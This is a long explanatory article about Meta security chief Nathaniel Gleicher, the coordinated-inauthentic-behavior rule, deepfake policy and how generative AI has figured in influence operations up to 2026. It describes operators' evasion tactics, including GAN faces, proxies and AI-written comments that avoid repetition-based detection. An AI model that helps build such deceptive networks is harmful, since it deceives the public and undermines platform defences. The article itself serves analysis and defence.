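# Nathaniel Gleicher on AI-enabled influence operations and deepfakes

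## Gleicher's career and the rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior

Nathaniel Gleicher is a computer scientist and lawyer who leads security policy at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He joined in 2018, and his work includes the company's response to influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. His colleagues look for the fake accounts behind an operation, remove them as a group and usually announce the removal. In that role, he also regularly speaks publicly about how manipulators use new technology, including deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show real people saying or doing things they never did.

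Gleicher came to Facebook from security work in government and industry. According to the Aspen Institute's short biography, *Nathaniel Gleicher*, he taught computer science and built and protected computer networks. He was a cybercrime prosecutor at the Justice Department and director for cybersecurity policy at the White House's National Security Council. Later he was head of cybersecurity strategy at Illumio, a security company. In a September 2018 interview with the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE, published as *Nathaniel Gleicher*, he said he had worked at the White House from 2013 to 2015. The interviewer noted that the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election, was already spreading disinformation about Ukraine in those years. Gleicher answered that this "wasn't a focus of my work in government", which had concentrated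 on espionage and other traditional cyber threats.

At the time of the interview, he had been at Facebook for seven months as head of cybersecurity policy. In 2020 his title was Head of Security Policy. GASA's *Nathaniel Gleicher*, a speaker page for a 2026 anti-scam summit, lists him as Director and Global Head of Security Policy and Counter-Fraud.

### How the definition moved

The rule Gleicher enforces against influence operations is called coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. His explanation of the rule has changed over the years in ways that affect who falls under it.

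In the 2018 interview, Gleicher described coordinated inauthentic behavior as a group of accounts that look independent but that one actor secretly coordinates. His example was a set of Brazilian news organizations that appeared unconnected but that domestic organizers were secretly running together. In May 2019 he gave a House subcommittee a broader definition, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Securing U.S. Election Infrastructure and Protecting Political Discourse* (2019). It covered accounts, Pages or Groups working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing, and gave fake accounts as an example of the deception.

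By 2020, fake accounts had become part of the test. Gleicher (2020), in *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher*, told the House Intelligence Committee that the company looked for a coordinated attempt to sway public debate for a strategic purpose, combined with fake accounts that were "central to the operation". He used this definition for "influence operations" and treated CIB as the form they take on Facebook, whether run by domestic campaigners or by a foreign or government actor. By 2021 the company was using "influence operation" more broadly, to include open campaigns by state media, and required fake accounts only for CIB. The 2023 definition of CIB, in a report that Gleicher co-signed, is almost word for word the 2020 definition of influence operations.

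If fifty real employees posted political comments under their own names on secret instructions from their boss, the 2018 wording would arguably cover them, since they look independent and are not, but the 2020 and 2023 wording would not, because none of the accounts is fake. The narrower test let Facebook's staff establish a violation without judging anyone's opinions, since a fake account already breaks the terms of service, whatever it posts. The company also has a lesser rule, against "inauthentic behavior", for some deception that it does not class as CIB. In 2023 it used that rule against a handful of Instagram accounts from Iran that posed as a conservative American news outlet.

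### Needles and the haystack

Gleicher described his method to Frontline as looking for needles in a haystack while also shrinking the haystack. The needles are the skilled operators, whom investigators search for by hand, starting from tactics they have seen before, a tip from law enforcement or a lead from an outside firm. They expand the search from there until they understand the operation well enough to remove its whole infrastructure, which can take weeks or months.

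Automated systems delete fake accounts in bulk. Many of these accounts belong to much less sophisticated people, but removing them leaves investigators with less to sift through and makes fake accounts harder for everyone to use. Gleicher also expected investigations and automated removal to help each other. Skilled operators tend to try new techniques first, so investigators who follow them should see those techniques early, and the company can then build countermeasures that work across the platform.

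The two halves differ greatly in scale. In his June 2020 testimony, Gleicher reported that Facebook had disabled about 1.7 billion fake accounts between January and March, over 99 percent of them before anyone had complained. It had taken down 18 networks so far that year, including three from Russia, two from Iran and two from the United States. A network is all the accounts, Pages and Groups that one operation runs. In his spoken remarks, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook, Twitter, Google Testimony Transcript on Election Interference, Disinformation* (2020), he added that Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in 2019.

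It is hard to know what to make of either number. The software often catches a fake account within minutes of its creation, so 1.7 billion gives little idea of how many fakes ordinary users ever met. And a count of takedowns can rise because investigators have improved or because there is more to find. When the FRONTLINE interviewer asked how the public could trust that he had enough resources, Gleicher pointed to the quickening pace of takedowns. He declined to say how many investigators he had. (By 2020 he was putting the team that works on inauthentic behavior at over 200 people.)

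### Three networks from 2023

Meta's *Third Quarter Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 4,789 Facebook accounts, run from China, that broke the rule. The operators took names and profile pictures from elsewhere on the internet, posed as Americans and posted about US politics and relations with China. They copied much of this material from X posts by politicians of both parties, including Nancy Pelosi, Matt Gaetz and Ron DeSantis's "war room", and sometimes carelessly left in X's abbreviation for a retweet. They also copied posts by Jim Jordan and Terri Sewell, who had each questioned Gleicher at a congressional hearing.

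This network would be hard to find by reading its posts, because real American politicians wrote the lines it copied, and a filter strict enough to catch the copies would also catch the originals. The deception was in the accounts. Some used the same name and picture on Facebook and X, and in mid-2023 a small portion of the supposed Americans switched to posing as Indians and began liking posts by a second China-based network, which was writing about India and Tibet. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that content alone cannot settle whether an account belongs to an operation, and they warn that calling real political commentary the work of a bot can itself stifle debate. They could not tell why the operators copied politicians, but it might have been to inflame partisans, build an audience or make the accounts look real. Meta removed the network before it had won any engagement from real communities,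 and only a small portion of the accounts' friends were in the United States.

The Russian network was small, with six Facebook accounts, one Page and three Instagram accounts, and had links to employees of RT, the state-controlled broadcaster. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta had started to label posts from Russian state media and show them to fewer people. The people behind the network responded by inventing two news brands that looked independent. Meta's automated systems quickly disabled their first two Pages. They returned with other fake and duplicate accounts, which investigators then found. The case therefore used both halves of Gleicher's method, automated enforcement and human investigation. It also shows that the network's offense was hiding who ran it, since Meta only labeled and demoted what state media posted openly. The takedown did not end the operation, which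 appears to have moved to other apps and started another brand.

A third case in the report concerns the return of a network that Facebook had removed for its behavior in October 2020, without establishing who was behind it. In 2023 the company found linked accounts and Pages aimed at audiences in Afghanistan, and the new evidence allowed investigators to trace both sets to IRIB, Iran's state broadcaster.

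### One post, three kinds of rule

Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, challenged the rule most sharply at the June 2020 hearing. He began with President Trump's post about the protests in Minneapolis, which included the line "When the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter had labeled the post for glorifying violence, while Facebook had taken no action. Gleicher said that he personally found the post abhorrent, but that his team did not make content decisions.

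Krishnamoorthi then asked what would happen if the IRA used a million bots and a billion dollars of advertising to spread the post. Gleicher said that anything using fake accounts for amplification would come down. The president's own post could stay up even if the network promoting it was removed.

Krishnamoorthi then asked about a case without fake accounts, in which the Russian Federation bought ads for the post under its own name and told Americans to look at what their president was saying. Gleicher replied that it was "a little hard to say" and mentioned that Facebook had begun blocking ads in the United States from state-controlled media one day earlier. This left the case open, because a government is not a media outlet. He had given a better answer the year before, in May 2019, when he told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that anyone who wanted to run political or issue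 ads before an election had to prove that they were a domestic advertiser. Russia would presumably fail that check, though for a reason unrelated to CIB.

In the last version the buyer was a private citizen, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian businessman behind the IRA. Gleicher said Facebook had banned Prigozhin and his organizations, so it would remove them whatever they did. He summed up the arrangement as enforcement on content, behavior and actors. A content rule concerns what a post says, a behavior rule such as CIB concerns how accounts operate, and an actor rule concerns who is using them.

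This division helps reconcile Gleicher's 2019 testimony about CIB with Facebook's bans on certain people for who they are. He said the company removes CIB networks for their deception, regardless of their views or the actors they represent. He relied on the same division in 2020 when Jackie Speier asked why Facebook took down foreign networks but left up an altered video of Nancy Pelosi. But the division leaves a gap. An openly Russian account that reposted the president's words would seem to break none of the three kinds of rule if it bought no ads, its owner was not on the banned list, and the words themselves were allowed.

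Facebook itself decides who has violated its rules. At the 2019 hearing, where Republicans accused the platforms of suppressing conservatives, Jim Jordan asked Gleicher who defines the "bad actors". Gleicher described the conduct that counts as a violation, which is the coordinated use of fake accounts and other assets to deceive people, but did not say who decides.

### Objections

Jim Himes, a Democrat from Connecticut, did not object to removing foreign networks but doubted that it addressed the main danger. He told Gleicher in 2020 that "authentic" and "community" were value-neutral words, since the Serbian nationalists whom Slobodan Milosevic stirred up in the 1990s were authentic and formed communities. He described American households as already full of explosive gas, so that a foreign power needed only to bring a match. He blamed the gas on ranking algorithms that promote whatever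 holds people's attention, including anger.

Gleicher answered that people click on divisive material but do not want to spend time on a platform full of it, and said this was why Facebook lowers the ranking of clickbait and favors posts from friends and family. Himes asked to see the studies behind this. Later in the hearing Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, asked whether engagement was the most important factor in the ranking. Gleicher said that no single factor had priority, but that algorithms were not his field, and he promised to follow up. When Himes returned to the subject in a second round of questions, Gleicher cited research by a team "at Harvard and elsewhere" which found that social media broke open the bubble for some people and hardened it for others.

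Himes was right on the narrow point that a takedown changes who takes part in a debate but not how posts are ranked. How much that matters depends on how much harm the networks would have done, and the 2023 cases do not settle it. Meta removed all three new networks in that report, two Chinese and one Russian, before they had engaged real communities. Early enforcement may have worked, or the networks may never have been going to matter.

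In September 2020, shortly after Facebook fired her, Sophie Zhang wrote a memo criticizing its handling of political manipulation around the world. *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah, 2020), a review for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, summarizes her charge that Facebook had let political operatives in many countries deceive voters on an enormous scale, with very little to stop them. Her best-known example was Honduras, where an administrator of President Juan Orlando Hernández's Page also controlled hundreds of other Pages made to look like individual people, which then liked his posts. Facebook took the network down in July 2019, nearly a year after she had reported it. The case also fits the later definition poorly, because a Page made to look like a person is not, strictly speaking, a fake account.

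Facebook rejected Zhang's account of its priorities and pointed out that it had by then removed more than 100 networks. This is a weak reply to a complaint about uneven enforcement, because the total doesn't show how many cases the company found but left waiting, or never looked for.

Outside researchers have the same difficulty with the tally. Colliver and colleagues counted 78 networks in Facebook's public reports from July 2018 to July 2020. Outside tips had prompted or helped with 29 of the removals. Russia and Iran were the most common origins, but the three researchers warn against treating this as a measure of where manipulation originates worldwide, since Facebook may be "finding what it looks for". They also could not reproduce the company's totals. Facebook claimed in October 2019 to have announced and removed over 50 networks in the previous year, but its reports for roughly that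 period covered 42.

Their warning also applies to later reports. Meta removed two Chinese networks between 2017 and November 2020, then five in 2023 alone, and Nimmo and colleagues call this the most notable change in the threat since the 2020 election. They may well be right, but people without access to Meta's data cannot tell how much of the increase came from more Chinese activity and how much from closer attention to China.

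Gleicher has answered this kind of complaint in two ways. In 2018, when the FRONTLINE interviewer said that the public had to take Facebook's word for it, he replied that the Atlantic Council think tank and the security company FireEye had published their own analyses of recent takedowns. In 2020 he told Congress that the law was unclear about what platforms could share, and that researchers' access had to be weighed against the privacy of innocent users caught up in a network. Colliver and colleagues accept the privacy concern, but they note that Twitter was already giving vetted researchers datasets of the networks it removed, whereas Facebook shared its data with a handful of partners.

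More data would not settle where to draw the boundary of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) compares a US marketing firm that recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters in online comments with the ordinary campaign practice of asking supporters to post in a coordinated way. Both are coordinated attempts to influence public debate. Facebook counts an operation as CIB only if it uses fake accounts, and acknowledges that this excludes many deceptive efforts.

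In a leaked internal report on "Stop the Steal", the campaign that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, some of the company's own staff argued that its focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were planning an insurrection. The rule, as Gleicher has worded it since 2020, does not cover people who organize under their own names.

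## AI-made faces and deepfake videos

Because the rule depends on fake accounts, people who run influence operations need photographs to make each account look like a real person. Many steal them, as the operators of the 4,789 Chinese accounts did, but an image search can trace a stolen photograph to its owner. A newly generated face avoids this problem because it has no owner and no earlier copies to find.

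Operators got such faces from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image of a face. The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs and estimates the chance that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. After many rounds, the discriminator can do little better than guess, and the generator can then be used alone to produce a new face from each new list of numbers. People who wanted a fake face in 2019 didn't have to train a GAN themselves. A number of websites had begun making fake faces over the previous year, according to *Now fake Facebook accounts are using fake faces*, a CNN story carried by KVIA that December.

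Ben Nimmo, who by 2022 led threat intelligence at Meta, explained the appeal of AI-made faces in an NPR story that LAist carried. With a person who doesn't exist, he said, "there's nobody who's going to complain about it".

### The first network with invented faces

In December 2019, Facebook took down the first known coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) operation to use photos made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) lists 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts, which people in Vietnam and the United States ran. The network promoted The BL ("The Beauty of Life"), a US-based media company that posted about impeachment, trade, family values and conservative ideology. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of the network's Pages, the vast majority of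 them outside the United States, and the network spent a little under $9.5 million on ads.

Facebook's investigators traced the network to Epoch Media Group, which owns *The Epoch Times*, and to people in Vietnam working for it. The newspaper's publisher denied any affiliation and said that a former employee had founded The BL. A Facebook spokesperson replied that executives at The BL had been active administrators of Epoch's Pages as recently as that morning.

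Only some of the accounts had AI-made photos, and those accounts posed as Americans to join Groups and post The BL's material there, so the 55 million followers should not be credited to the photos. Facebook also did not say how many of the followers were real.

In *#OperationFFS*, Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) examined part of the network for Graphika, a company that investigates disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). (Nimmo was then at Graphika.) In DFRLab's (2019) summary, the faces look like the most modern part of a rather crude operation. Dozens of accounts had AI-made photos, but others had stolen ones, sometimes of a person whose sex plainly didn't match the supposed owner's. The operators had created some accounts in batches a few minutes apart and used a scheduling tool to keep them posting. In some Groups, every administrator was fake.

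Gleicher told the New York Times that this was "the first time we've seen a systemic use" of AI photos to make accounts look more authentic. He said the photos had not made the accounts harder for Facebook's automated systems to detect, because those systems focus on patterns of behavior. The story also ran in The Sunday Guardian as *Facebook discovers fakes that show evolution of disinformation*.

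This is believable for individual accounts, many of which the systems had already removed. But disabling accounts one at a time had not stopped the operators from making more, and the network as a whole kept going. Gleicher's team had been investigating The BL since July, and before the takedown the fact-checking sites Snopes and Lead Stories had both reported on its artificial faces. Snopes had also criticized Facebook for apparently doing nothing.

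### How a face can give an account away

In the 2023 threat report that Gleicher co-signed, Nimmo and colleagues state that more than two-thirds of the coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) networks Meta took down in 2022 included accounts with profile pictures probably made by a GAN. The figure counts networks, so a network with a few such pictures among hundreds of accounts counts the same as one that used them for every account.

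The same report mentions that AI-made images sometimes led researchers, including Meta's own, to the networks behind them. GANs were bad at rendering backgrounds and anything that should match on both sides of a face, such as earrings or the two halves of a pair of glasses. The BL's fake faces had flaws in their earrings, glasses and backgrounds. A subtler sign was the position of the eyes. The most popular models were trained on photographs cropped so that the eyes were always in the same place, so the faces they made had their eyes there too. An investigator could overlay suspicious profile pictures and check whether the eyes lined up.

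Researchers turned this into a detection method in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024). They checked the eye position in profile pictures from a random sample of active Twitter users, had people review the candidates, and estimated that at least 0.021 to 0.044 percent of active accounts used GAN faces, or around 10,000 accounts on a given day. The accounts they studied closely spread scams and spam as well as coordinated messages, so a GAN photo suggested a fake account but not necessarily an influence operation.

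These clues are much less useful now. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that Midjourney, which generates images from written instructions, can draw symmetrical glasses and change or remove them on request. The two-thirds figure comes from a period when AI photos were unusually easy to recognize. If Meta reported a lower share today, it might only mean that operators had switched tools. Gleicher's point about behavior matters more now than in 2019, because operators can create and coordinate accounts in the same ways whichever program generated the faces.

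Spamouflage, a long-running influence operation based in China and active on more than 50 platforms, later tried videos of AI-generated faces and artificial voices. According to Nimmo and colleagues, Meta took down a cluster of its accounts in 2023 after Graphika reported that the operation was posting videos with AI-generated newsreaders on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Meta later removed a cluster of Spamouflage comments aimed at Canadians. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that the operation had also used audio that was probably AI-generated in a doctored YouTube video, which got almost no engagement from real users. But most of the Chinese networks that Meta removed that year failed to build an audience with any material, so their failure with AI video is weak evidence that AI video is ineffective.

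### Pelosi and Zelensky

Meta could remove Spamouflage's accounts for their behavior, without judging what they posted. A rule about behavior is much less useful when a false video comes from an unknown source and ordinary people share it. Meta then has to judge the video itself, and it reached different decisions in two well-known cases.

The first video, from 2019, showed Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Someone had slowed down real footage of her so that she seemed to slur her words, as if drunk. YouTube took the video down almost immediately, while Facebook left it up.

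Jackie Speier, the Democrat whose district included Facebook's headquarters, asked Gleicher why at the June 2020 hearing. According to Rev's transcript, he said that Facebook worked with more than 60 outside fact-checking organizations. When one of them rated such a video false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and covered it with a warning, after which shares "radically drop". Speier asked why the company would not remove something it knew to be false. Gleicher called it "a really difficult balance" and said that a deleted video would still exist elsewhere online, where people looking for it would find it. Speier replied that there would always be bad actors, and that this did not excuse Facebook from doing its best.

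Gleicher's account leaves out the time before the warning appears. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported that Facebook itself had said it moved too slowly to limit the Pelosi video. Adam Schiff had opened the hearing by cautioning that a visceral first impression is almost impossible to repair, even if people later learn it was false.

The Zelensky video appeared on March 16, 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), hackers changed the ticker on a Ukraine 24 news broadcast that day. The messages, supposedly from President Volodymyr Zelensky, urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel then reported that hackers had also put a deepfake of him, with a similar message, on Ukrainian websites. The channel shared a copy of the video created only two hours before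 the upload. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, spread both the ticker messages and the video.

That afternoon, Gleicher wrote on Twitter that the video had appeared on "a reportedly compromised website and then started showing across the internet" (quoted in Metz, 2022). He said his teams had found and removed it earlier that day under Meta's policy against misleading manipulated media, and had notified other platforms. YouTube also removed copies, but Metz, reporting for CNN, could still find the video there and on Twitter that afternoon, in posts that made clear it was fake.

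Zelensky quickly replied with his own video. The Independent's *Facebook removes 'deepfake' video of Ukrainian president* reported that in it he told the Russian forces to give up instead. Weeks earlier, the Ukrainian army's official Facebook account had warned that such videos might come, with a picture of what appeared to be Zelensky in a similar shirt at the same podium.

The fake was also poorly made. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, pointed out to Metz that the picture was low-resolution, which helps hide errors, and that the figure stared straight ahead and never moved its arms. Many Ukrainians mocked it. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune (2022) that the fake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could respond quickly, but that nobody should assume later ones would be so badly made. Even this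 one left some doubt, since some commenters in Russia guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind.

### A rule about technology

In January 2020, between the two videos, Facebook adopted a rule on manipulated media. Monika Bickert, its vice president of global policy management, announced it, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reprints the main passages. Facebook would remove a video only if it met two conditions. AI had to have merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the video looked authentic. The editing also had to be unnoticeable to an average person and likely to make someone think that the subject "said words that they did not actually say". The rule exempted parody and videos edited only to cut words or change their order.

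The Pelosi video would fail both conditions, since its maker used ordinary editing to slow down words she had really said. The Zelensky video was made with AI, and its speech was invented. It is less clear whether an average person would have missed the manipulation, given how many people laughed at the video, but Meta apparently either thought so or acted without settling the question.

The difference in outcome is easier to defend than the rule that produced it. A false order to surrender can get soldiers killed within hours, before any fact-checker has rated it, whereas there is usually time to correct a video that makes a politician look drunk. But neither of the rule's two conditions concerns danger. The rule would not have applied if an impersonator in makeup had read out the same order, although Meta might have removed that video under a separate rule on misinformation that risks imminent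 physical harm. Gleicher argued to Speier that a deleted video still exists elsewhere, but that was just as true of the Zelensky video, which Meta removed. Taking a video off Facebook can be worthwhile even if copies remain elsewhere, which was close to Speier's point.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, reached a similar view of the rule in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). The case concerned a seven-second clip of Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, at her instruction. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to be groping her, and a Facebook user posted it with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". The Board agreed that the post could stay up because the rule did not cover videos altered without AI, as this one was, or videos showing people doing things they had not done.

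The Board called the rule itself "incoherent". Meta said that when it wrote the rule, fake speech had seemed the most misleading kind of manipulation and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true, and saw no reason to exclude audio, which offers fewer clues that it is fake. It also found that preventing people from being misled did not by itself justify restricting speech, and told Meta to name the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting.

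Speier would probably not have liked the Board's remedy. The Board wanted the rule to cover more kinds of manipulation, but it wanted Meta to label manipulated content instead of removing it, unless the content broke another rule. It argued that removal can itself feed distrust and accusations of a cover-up. A minority of members would have taken the Biden clip down because it offered false evidence of a serious crime.

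### Labels without fact-checkers

Meta accepted the recommendations and said in its *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* that it would start labeling AI-generated content in May 2024 and stop removing videos solely under the old rule in July. Since then, Meta would remove a new Zelensky deepfake only if it broke another rule, such as the one on imminent physical harm.

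The treatment Gleicher had described to Speier has fared worse. It relied on fact-checkers to trigger the warning on the Pelosi video and to limit its spread. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. A note does not reduce a post's distribution. A similar video of an American politician would now carry a warning only if enough users agreed on a note or Meta's staff decided to label it.

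Recent cases suggest that staff often do not get that far. In June 2025 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a post with a deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertising a gambling app. According to The Verge's *The Oversight Board says Meta has an AI deepfake problem*, the post had more than 600,000 views and users had reported it over 50 times. The Board said that Meta's reviewers were not "empowered" to enforce the company's policy against deepfake scams.

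The next case came from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. A user in the Philippines who posed as a news source posted an AI-generated video of damaged buildings with the words "Live now - Haifa". TechSpot reported that several people flagged the video, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the video did not break its misinformation rules and left it up, according to the company's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025).

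In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, meant for AI content that could deceive people about important matters. Even the standard "AI Info" label reached a video only if the uploader admitted using AI or someone referred the post to a specialist team, which rarely happened. In the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, some members said Meta should also show high-risk videos to fewer people or stop recommending them. This would restore part of what fact-checkers' ratings used to do. Meta promised changes where "technically and operationally possible", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On the same day YouTube, which had been quicker to remove the Pelosi video, introduced a tool that lets public figures find deepfakes of themselves and request their removal.

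By May the Board had another case, about an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar from that year's election campaign. In a public comment on the case, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) argued that Meta's threshold for applying its labels is too high. The network wants Meta to label any video with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

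## How much generative AI has helped influence operations

People who run influence operations can use AI to write posts in languages they don't speak or to produce text for thousands of fake accounts. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Nimmo and colleagues, including Gleicher, wrote that known operators' use of AI had so far been "limited and not very effective". They did not expect generative AI to make much difference.

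### Why Meta expected modest gains

Their argument extends what Gleicher said in 2019 about AI-made faces, that Facebook detects fake accounts by their behavior. Operators have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts before they can post much. Each step can leave traces, such as a batch of accounts created from the same place, so better text and pictures should not help operators much.

Nimmo and colleagues also argued that skilled operators were never short of material. The Chinese network that copied American politicians' posts had plenty without AI. Most operators did lack an audience of real people, which Nimmo's team thought generative AI was unlikely to provide.

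The claim about traces draws on the Online Operations Kill Chain, a framework that Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, then also at Meta, published in March 2023. It divides an operation into phases. Operators acquire accounts and websites, disguise them, gather information, coordinate, and test and evade a platform's defenses. They then post without a specific audience in mind or approach chosen targets, and try to survive a takedown. Few operations go through every phase. Defenders use the framework to find the earliest point where they could have stopped an operation, and to compare operations that seem unrelated.

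In its March 2026 threat report, Meta worked through the example of a network that people in Iran had aimed mainly at Americans. The network had 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and Pages. Its operators had started on X in 2024, posing as dozens of invented US residents who shared one another's posts. When they acquired accounts on Instagram, they used proxy servers and probably clean devices to hide their location.

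To disguise the accounts, the operators gave a small group of "creators" detailed backstories and several AI-generated portraits each. One was a political scientist with a PhD, and another was an Albanian cartoonist. A larger group of "amplifiers" liked and commented on the creators' posts. After the takedown, the operators came back with hastily made accounts that did little except comment.

AI helped these operators disguise their accounts, but investigators still connected the accounts through their infrastructure and shared behavior, which better portraits could not hide. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram part of the network, yet Meta described its engagement with real communities as negligible, so follower counts can be misleading.

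In the 2023 report, Nimmo and colleagues also warned that generative AI could help spammers and influence operators produce more convincing material for audiences whose language or culture they did not know. They wanted defenses to grow along with the volume of material. They also worried that someone could produce a fake during a crisis and a politician or news outlet could repeat it before anyone had checked it.

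The claim that material was never scarce applies only to "sophisticated" operators, so it doesn't contradict the warning about language skills, though the two fit together awkwardly. It also leaves open how much AI might help other operators.

There was also little evidence from 2023, at least for text. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had asked forecasters whether Meta would report an operation that used a large language model that year, and it found no sign of one in Meta's 2023 reports. Operators may not have been using such models, or investigators may not have recognized the output. Mandiant, Google's security firm, had independently judged that effective use of AI "remains limited", but it expected AI to significantly help operators with few resources.

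### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, ahead of that year's elections, Meta began requiring advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or audio that had been digitally created or altered in ads about politics, elections or social issues. The rule applied to material that showed a real person saying or doing something they had not, depicted an invented person or event, or imitated a recording of a real event. In February, Meta and 19 other companies, including Google, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord in Munich promising to work on detecting and labeling deceptive AI election content.

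Covert operators who lie about their identity will presumably lie on a disclosure form too. The disclosure rule was more useful against campaigns that advertise under their own names, and it gave Meta grounds to act against an ad without proving who was behind it.

An earlier case in Slovakia showed what such measures could miss. Shortly before the September 2023 election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. It came out during the quiet period before voting, when Slovak law restricts campaigning and coverage. Fact-checkers identified the audio as fake, and Nimmo and colleagues cite their work in Slovakia as an example of effective fact-checking.

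That seems generous, because Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only video at the time, and a fact-check published during the quiet period had little time to reach voters. Šimečka's party lost, although nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

During 2024 several of Gleicher's colleagues reported on the influence operations Meta was finding. In May the company described six from the first quarter. STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran one of them through fake accounts that posed as local people in the United States and Canada. The accounts left comments, probably written by AI, about the war in Gaza under posts by news organizations and politicians. Real users often replied that the comments were propaganda.

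Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said AI might let operators work faster or produce more but had not really affected the company's ability to find them. David Agranovich, Meta's threat disruption policy director, told reporters that the industry's existing defenses "already apply and appear to be effective", according to eNCA's *Meta says generative AI deception held in check*.

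OpenAI published its own findings the same week. It had caught five operations using its models, including STOIC and Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation that spreads fake news sites. It rated none of them above two on a six-step scale of impact. OpenAI's assessment is not fully independent of Meta's, because Nimmo, who devised the scale, had moved from Meta to OpenAI by then.

In August, Meta wrote that AI was giving Russian operators only "incremental" gains in productivity and content. In December, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, reported that the company had taken down about 20 new influence operations that year. He also wrote that during the major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated.

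The 1 percent figure counts against the fear that deepfakes would flood the 2024 elections, but it is much weaker evidence about influence operations. Fact-checkers rate few posts, mostly ones that make a checkable claim and are already spreading. They would rarely rate a comment like STOIC's, which gave an opinion under someone else's post, and they might not know that AI had written it.

### From some networks to all of them

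Meta's public reporting slowed in 2025. After the May report, Meta announced in August that it was changing the format, and the next report did not come out until December. Since then, Meta has published reports twice a year, most recently in March and August 2026.

In the December 2025 report, Meta wrote that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI. Operators who would once have needed a cartoonist, a designer and a translator could now do without them. Meta had not seen AI make the networks more successful or bring a "step change" in their ability to avoid detection.

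Every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network in Meta's August 2026 report had used generative AI in some form that Meta could identify, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. The "limited" in "limited and not very effective" is therefore out of date. It is harder to say whether "not very effective" still holds, because the report has no networks without AI for comparison.

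Doppelganger shows that an influence operation can persist with little polished content. In 2023 its operators copied articles from American news outlets, altered them to question US democracy, and published them on sites with names like Spicy Conspiracy and 50 States of Lie. By late 2024 its main activity on Meta's platforms was running large numbers of ads that consisted of images with a few words on top and didn't link to any website. Meta calls these "memes to nowhere" and reports that automated systems usually block them before anyone sees them.

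The ads stopped for more than a month in early 2026. They returned in March, attacking Hungary's opposition Tisza party before the election there, and by late May they were targeting France and Germany again.

Organizations connected to Doppelganger also ran smaller, more careful campaigns. ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019, was behind a network that promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. One of the network's apparently AI-generated personas was "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia. The operators also used AI to make videos in which the personas matched their profile photos, which would previously have taken a lot of manual work.

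Another Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be Israeli and published an index of countries' sovereignty. The network's accounts had AI-generated faces, videos of the same faces, biographies and research articles. Its operators spent about $6,400 on ads. About 200 accounts followed its Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

This is close to what Nimmo and colleagues predicted in 2023. AI made the institute look much more complete, and hardly anyone came.

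### When AI runs the accounts

The 2023 argument is about AI as a way to make content. Some operators now use AI for other parts of their work, where the argument is weaker.

An influence-for-hire operation in Israel, also in the August 2026 report, had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Its operators connected fake accounts to an AI company's programming interface so that software could automatically write and publish a comment suited to each post. The comments made the operation's main accounts look popular, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". Investigators have often caught fake accounts because the accounts repeated one another. Writing a different comment for each post removes that clue, although the accounts still have to appear under the right posts at the right times.

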